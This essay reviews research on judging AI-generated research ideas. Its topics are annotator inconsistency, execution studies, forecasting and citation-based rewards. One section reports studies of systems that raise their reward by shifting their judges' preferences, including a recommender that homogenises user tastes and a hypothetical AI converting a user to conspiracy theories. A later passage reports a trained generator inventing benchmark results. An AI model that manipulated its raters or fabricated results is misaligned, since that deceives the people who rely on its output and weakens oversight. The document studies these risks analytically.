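Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers. One annotator scored a stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that 25 reflected no preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, 4 a problem with the task, and 1 a real but unsettled opinion. These figures cover only ratings already known to conflict.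 Among all 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person rated, about 20 per cent had scores at least 15 points apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were. The more consistent annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. But high ratings could be a cause of consistency as well as a result of it, because someone who scores most requests near 100 has little room to contradict herself.

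Inconsistent answers can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers A to B in three quarters of contexts has a weak preference, and that a developer can justify training on it. They object to treating that answer the same way as one that reflects no preference at all.

Scientists probably have more settled views on ideas close to their own work than annotators have on greetings. But a rater with no opinion on, say, how far an idea departs from her field's concepts still has to give a score. The ICC of 0.586 at Duke can't rule this out, because someone who answers 6 to everything by habit also looks consistent. An "I don't know" option would help. If many raters choose it for a criterion, a developer can learn little about what experts value from a change in that criterion's scores.

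### A system that changes its judges

The main objection to following current standards is that the system may influence them. If its reward depends on what judges think at the time, it can increase that reward either by producing better work or by making the judges easier to please.

Recommender systems, which choose what people see next on a website, illustrate the problem. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shift with what they see. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove the users' tastes towards a single point. One that planned only for the next step had the same effect, but weaker.

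To discourage this, they penalise a recommender according to how far its apparent success depends on changed tastes:

penalty = value of the chosen items by the user's new tastes − value of the same items by the tastes the user would otherwise have had

The researchers approximate the tastes a user would otherwise have had by simulating a recommender that picks items at random. On their measure, the recommender with long-term goals did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, and the short-sighted one did 40 per cent worse than one trained with the penalty. These results come from simulations, and at the time nobody had measured how often real recommenders shift preferences in harmful ways.

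For an ideation system, a developer could estimate the penalty with real people. She could randomly choose which scientists use the system for six months, then have all the scientists rate the same new ideas. If the users' ratings average 7.0 and the others' average 6.2, the system has changed its users' standards by 0.8 points, which could be an improvement or a decline.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work through a simpler case. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Showing him the material is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a system that adds up Bob's reactions at each step gets

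total after n steps = −100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, and it will have served him well by its own measure.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when preferences change. Here is how each would apply to experts who rate ideas.

| Objective | Whose standards count | Main weakness |
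|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those experts hold at each rating | Making experts easier to please pays off |
| Final reward | Those experts hold at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those experts held at the start | Old mistakes become permanent |
| Natural shifts reward | Those experts would have developed without the system | No credit for improving experts' judgement beyond that |
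| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those experts could come to hold | Doing nothing may be the only option |

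ParetoUD allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could come to hold, so in Bob's case the system leaves him alone. Final reward is the riskiest objective here, because it rewards converting him even if the system plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

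How much this matters depends on how a system operates. The Duke system picked ideas for only one more survey and could not plan to influence anyone. The risk is greater for a system that learns from the same group of scientists over many months.

### Original, current or endorsed standards?

The case for keeping the original standard is strongest when the purpose is comparison. Everyone knows what the target is, and a system gains nothing directly by persuading its judges. But a system trained on old ratings keeps the mistakes in them. If a panel gave low scores to ideas based on an unpopular theory, the system will keep rejecting such ideas even after the evidence comes to support the theory. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on what a client valued at the outset. It continues to encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he might otherwise have come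 to question.

Judging a system by people's original standards doesn't remove every incentive to influence them either. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

Following the current standard respects the people who would have to do the work. A scientist deciding which project to start this year gains little from knowing what her colleagues admired three years ago. Son and colleagues take this position by treating present preferences as the most important. The position is safest when the system has had no contact with its judges, for example because each survey recruits a new panel, and weakest when the same people use the system every day and their reactions are its only reward.

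The remaining option is to follow only the changes that raters endorse after reflection. A developer could show a scientist the two scores she gave the same idea at different times, without revealing which came later, and ask which one she stands by and why. If she has since noticed that the proposed sample is too small, the system should learn from the newer score. If she can't explain the difference, it is better to average the two.

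Reflection won't explain every change in standards. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* reports interviews with five of its annotators. Some said they had come to see apparent irony as manipulation, but the annotators had also noticed changes they didn't fully understand. People can also invent reasons for a change afterwards. The deeper difficulty is that people whose standards have shifted will judge the shift by their new standards, so Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his own conversion.

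Endorsement is therefore better evidence when some of it comes from people whose standards haven't changed. Scientists who have never used the system could read the reasons, without the scores, and say whether they find them convincing. This would slow a system down and sometimes block a real improvement that outsiders don't yet understand. Those drawbacks are acceptable for an automated judge that will influence which projects a laboratory pursues, but the check would hardly justify them for a tool that only sorts a reading list.

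## Are research outcomes a firmer standard than expert ratings?

Outcomes are a firmer standard for whether an idea works, because reviewers can look at results instead of guessing. But outcomes still involve human judgement, because the main study of executed ideas measured them with a second round of expert ratings, and citations reflect what other researchers chose to mention during a particular period.

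### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) follows up the team's earlier finding that experts rate AI-generated ideas above human ones. In the earlier study, 49 researchers and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas in natural language processing (NLP), and 79 reviewers rated them without knowing their source. The reviewers judged the AI ideas significantly more novel, and also gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

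For the follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random from the topics each researcher preferred, so that 19 received human ideas and 24 received AI ideas. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews.

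| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change | Extra fall for AI ideas | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

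The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. There is strong evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further, but only weak evidence that the human ideas ended up better. With one average score per idea, none of the differences after execution is significant (the smallest P value is 0.175). In a separate analysis that treats all 181 reviews as independent, human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, so this analysis overstates the evidence. Si and colleagues accept that they can't confirm their preregistered hypothesis that the two groups would differ after execution.

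Neither group did well. Both averaged between 3 and 5 on the form's effectiveness scale, where 3 means the method was mostly on par with existing ones and 5 means its results were mixed.

### What reviewers could see only after execution

The first reviewers had to imagine the results. One wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and many assumed the method would work when they scored an idea. The second reviewers could see the measured results, and nearly all of them commented on performance. One marked down an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. These reviewers also raised missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and results that might not generalise, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

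Execution also exposed problems in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist. Six AI proposals planned to have people evaluate the outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. No human proposal needed that change. For one of the six, the planned study with native speakers had been a major reason for its high excitement scores, and a later reviewer listed the lack of human evaluation as a weakness. Reviewers therefore scored a weaker project after execution than before. But this change explains little of the overall result, because without these six proposals, the AI ideas' scores for overall quality still fell 1.38 points more than the human ideas' scores.

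### Luck, standards or information?

Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random rather than choosing highly rated ones, so the fall isn't regression to the mean caused by selection. The 24 AI ideas could still have received high first scores by chance, but the P values already allow for that, since noise in the first scores widens the spread of the changes. Dropouts are more of a worry, because 23 of the 66 people who started didn't finish. Si and colleagues put all but one of the dropouts down to personal reasons, but people may have been more likely to give up on disappointing projects.

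Stricter standards overall are also an unlikely explanation. The second panel came from a similar population and used a similar form, and judging by the names in the acknowledgements, about a third of its members had also reviewed for the first study. More importantly, the 19 human ideas serve as controls, like the single control idea at Duke, and their scores hardly moved on three of the four measures. Their overall score fell by 0.63 points, which might reflect a tougher standard for finished papers, but the AI ideas lost about three times as much.

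A change in what the scores meant is harder to rule out. Reviewers had to predict "effectiveness" on the first form but could judge it from the results on the second. Reviewers of finished papers also demanded more rigour, which would lower AI ideas' scores more if those ideas tend to lead to weaker experiments. The second set of scores therefore reflects both better information and a different standard, and the design can't separate the two. Separating them would have required some of the second reviewers to rate the original proposals as well, without seeing any results.

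Better information is the most natural explanation for the fall in effectiveness scores, because they depend directly on the experiments. It is a less convincing explanation for novelty, since running an experiment doesn't make a method less original. Reviewers may have noticed that a grand-sounding method was essentially a familiar one once somebody had built it. Poor results may also have lowered their opinion of everything else. Changes in an idea's novelty score correlated at 0.81 with changes in its overall score and at 0.43 with changes in its effectiveness score.

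### Do early ratings predict results?

On average, experts overrated the AI ideas. But a developer who filters one system's output needs to know whether the better-rated ideas in a group do better when someone tries them. In this study, they did not do noticeably better. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For the excitement scores of AI ideas it was −0.32, although with 24 ideas that could be chance.

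Pooling the two correlations for overall quality gives about 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.30 to 0.33, so a modest link is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Noise in the ratings would weaken any correlation, but not by this much. If both averages had a reliability of about 0.72, as the average of three NeurIPS reviewers does, a perfect link would still appear as a correlation of 0.72.

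This is direct evidence of how early ratings relate to later results, but it covers only 43 ideas, all prompting techniques, and the later results are themselves ratings.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts for forecasts instead of quality ratings and checked them against measured results. Each question described two methods that a published paper had compared and asked which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. Five NLP researchers answered each of 45 questions, and their majority vote was right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1 per cent of the time, which is weak evidence of consensus because five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time.

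A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and equipped with a literature search answered 29 of the 45 questions correctly, while the experts answered 22 correctly. The seven-question gap could be due to chance, and the 45 questions were chosen to be hard. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, however, the system's accuracy was 77 per cent. It also scored 63.6 per cent on unpublished projects, which could not have appeared in its training data or literature search. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports a similar advantage for language models in another field.

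The experts' poor forecasts suggest that experts often can't tell from a description whether a method will work. They don't prove that expert ratings are worthless, because forecasting a winner is a different task from rating an idea's quality. None of these studies follows expert-rated ideas long enough to see whether other scientists cite or use them.

### Matching ideas to papers published later

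In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) evaluates research ideas without running experiments, by checking whether other researchers later published something similar. Llama 3.3, an open model, generated 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half after being given papers from before June 2023 and half from a prompt that named only the topic. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers published over the next 30 months.

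To find matches, a model called SPECTER2 turns each idea, and each paper's title and abstract, into a list of 768 numbers. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A paper counts as a match if it is among the 20 most similar to the idea and its similarity is at least 0.96. Each paper has an impact score:

impact = 0.6 × normalised citations + 0.4 × top venue

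Normalised citations run from 0 for the least-cited paper in the pool to 1 for the most-cited. The venue term is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest impact score among its matches, or 0 if it has none.

The ideas based on papers had an average outcome score of 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. An automated judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups nearly equal averages for overall quality, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Among the 100 ideas based on papers, those the judge rated as more novel tended to have lower outcome scores (rank correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

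That conclusion doesn't follow, because the outcome score penalises originality. An idea scores zero if nobody else has it, or if nobody pursues it within 30 months, whether it is brilliant or useless. Even a judge that recognised unusual ideas perfectly could therefore show a negative correlation. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and considers it an acceptable trade-off. A fairer test would leave out the 19 ideas without a match and check whether the correlation persists among the other 81. The correlation is weak anyway, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variance in ranks, and among the ideas written without papers it was a non-significant −0.14.

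The score also depends more on conference reviewers than on citations. The median idea based on papers scored 0.403, and a paper at a leading conference earns 0.4 from its venue alone, so citations seem to have contributed about 0.003. A few papers have so many citations that the rest are close to zero on the normalised scale. For a typical idea, the score depends mainly on whether peer reviewers accepted at least one similar paper.

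Ideas in crowded fields also have an advantage because they match more papers. If a fifth of all papers appear at leading conferences, an idea with nine independent matches has an 87 per cent chance of matching at least one of those papers, compared with 49 per cent for an idea with three. The two sets of ideas averaged 9.0 and 3.3 matches, so some of the gap between them may reflect how closely they resembled popular work.

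The test also doesn't cleanly measure forecasting, because Llama's training data run to December 2023, six months into the forecast period, and may include some of the papers.

*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) places this kind of test among benchmarks that score agreement with one actual outcome. It instead favours having proposals state in advance what result would refute them. This doesn't penalise unusual ideas, but somebody still has to run the experiment.

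### Training a system towards predicted impact

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* uses citations as a training target. It takes 100,000 papers from computer science and related fields, published between 2010 and 2024, and reduces each to a research goal and an idea. It sorts the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to at least 40, using counts from March 2026. A reward model trained on some of these papers put unseen papers in the right class 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5 and about 20 per cent for guessing. The paper then uses reinforcement learning to train a generator to write ideas that the reward model places in the higher classes.

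Predicting the class of an old paper is easier than predicting the class of a new one. The sample was balanced across years, and the test set was not limited to later papers. The model could therefore learn from papers published in 2022 which topics had taken off, then use that to classify test papers from 2018.

Three LLM judges compared the generator's ideas for 7,472 research goals with the ideas from the real papers and decided whether each new idea was impactful. By majority vote, 30.7 per cent of the ideas passed before training and 51.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. All three judges found an improvement, but their acceptance rates differed widely. GPT-5.1 accepted 19.9 per cent of the final ideas, while GPT-4.1 accepted 81.8 per cent. Nobody carried out any of the ideas or waited to see whether similar work attracted citations. GPT-4o, the third judge, had put real papers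 in the right citation class only 23.9 per cent of the time.

One sample output from the trained generator described a named architecture for detecting faked faces and included a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built the architecture. The untrained generator's proposal for the same goal contained no such claim. A single example proves little, but invented results can be a sign that a system is over-optimising a learned score.

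*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains in impact, of up to 32 percentage points, but this is again predicted impact. The training reward comes from an automated judge that scores proposals for feasibility, relevance and distance from earlier work. Distance thus makes up a third of the reward, whereas Jiang's measure rewards only similarity to what others soon publish. A system trained on one could easily do badly on the other, even though both are meant to identify promising research.

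### Citations are human judgements too

A paper's citation count adds up many authors' decisions to cite it. Those authors know more than someone reading a proposal, since they can see the finished work and may have tried to use it. But their decisions also depend on things other than quality. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* lists field norms, visibility, popularity and the advantages of well-known institutions among them.

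How papers rank by citations also depends on when the citations are counted. Suppose one paper receives ten citations a year for three years and then none, while another receives none for five years and then 20 a year. After three years, the first averages ten citations a year and the second zero. After ten years, the first averages three and the second ten. The training labels divide citations by a paper's age, but this doesn't remove the problem, because papers don't collect citations at a steady rate. The developer's choice of when to count would still determine which paper a system learns to prefer.

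Citation counts shift with fashion, much as expert ratings drift. When a subject becomes popular, papers on it collect more citations without being any better, so a generator trained on those counts can raise its score by choosing that subject. Labels based on the past decade's citations may also be out of date by the time the system uses them.

### What each standard costs and measures

Testing an idea by carrying it out is expensive even for simple projects. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. That comes to about $2,900 per idea, before computing costs. Prompting techniques are unusually quick to test, so an idea that needs a laboratory or a newly trained model could cost far more.

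| | Expert ratings | Execution | Later impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Minutes to weeks | About three months for prompting ideas, plus review | 30 months in Jiang's test, often longer |
| Cost | A few minutes of an expert's time per idea | About $2,900 per idea, plus computing | Little beyond the wait |
| What it measures | How promising a proposal looks | How well one researcher's version worked | How far others took up similar work |
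| How to game it | Confident prose and plausible detail | Weak baselines, easy benchmarks and safe ideas | Fashionable topics and self-citation |

*IdeaScientist* also points out that an execution result mixes the quality of the idea with the skill of whoever implements it. In the study by Si and colleagues, only one person carried out each idea, so a project might have failed because of a bad idea or an unlucky choice of settings. Randomisation balances differences in implementation across the two groups, but it doesn't make the result for a single idea reliable. Having two researchers carry out the same idea independently would show how repeatable outcomes are, just as a second rating does for opinions.

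Another limitation is that the researchers recruited by Si and colleagues had to keep the method fixed, so their results show how good the first version of an idea was and may understate what it could have led to. Li and Chen (2026) argue in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. Revising an idea only on paper is a poor substitute, because nobody can know whether the new version is better until someone runs it. In ten of 26 cases that Li and Chen examined, a judge reading only the text preferred an untested rewrite to the version the researchers had carried out.

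The cheapest way to use outcomes is to check ratings against them. A developer could have experts rate a large set of ideas, then pay to have a random sample carried out, including low-rated ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between ratings and results, she would need to test about 85 ideas, which would cost roughly $240,000 at these rates. A correlation of 0.5 would take only about 29 ideas, or $83,000. Testing only the top-rated ideas would save money but narrow the range of ratings, making it harder to tell whether ratings predict results.
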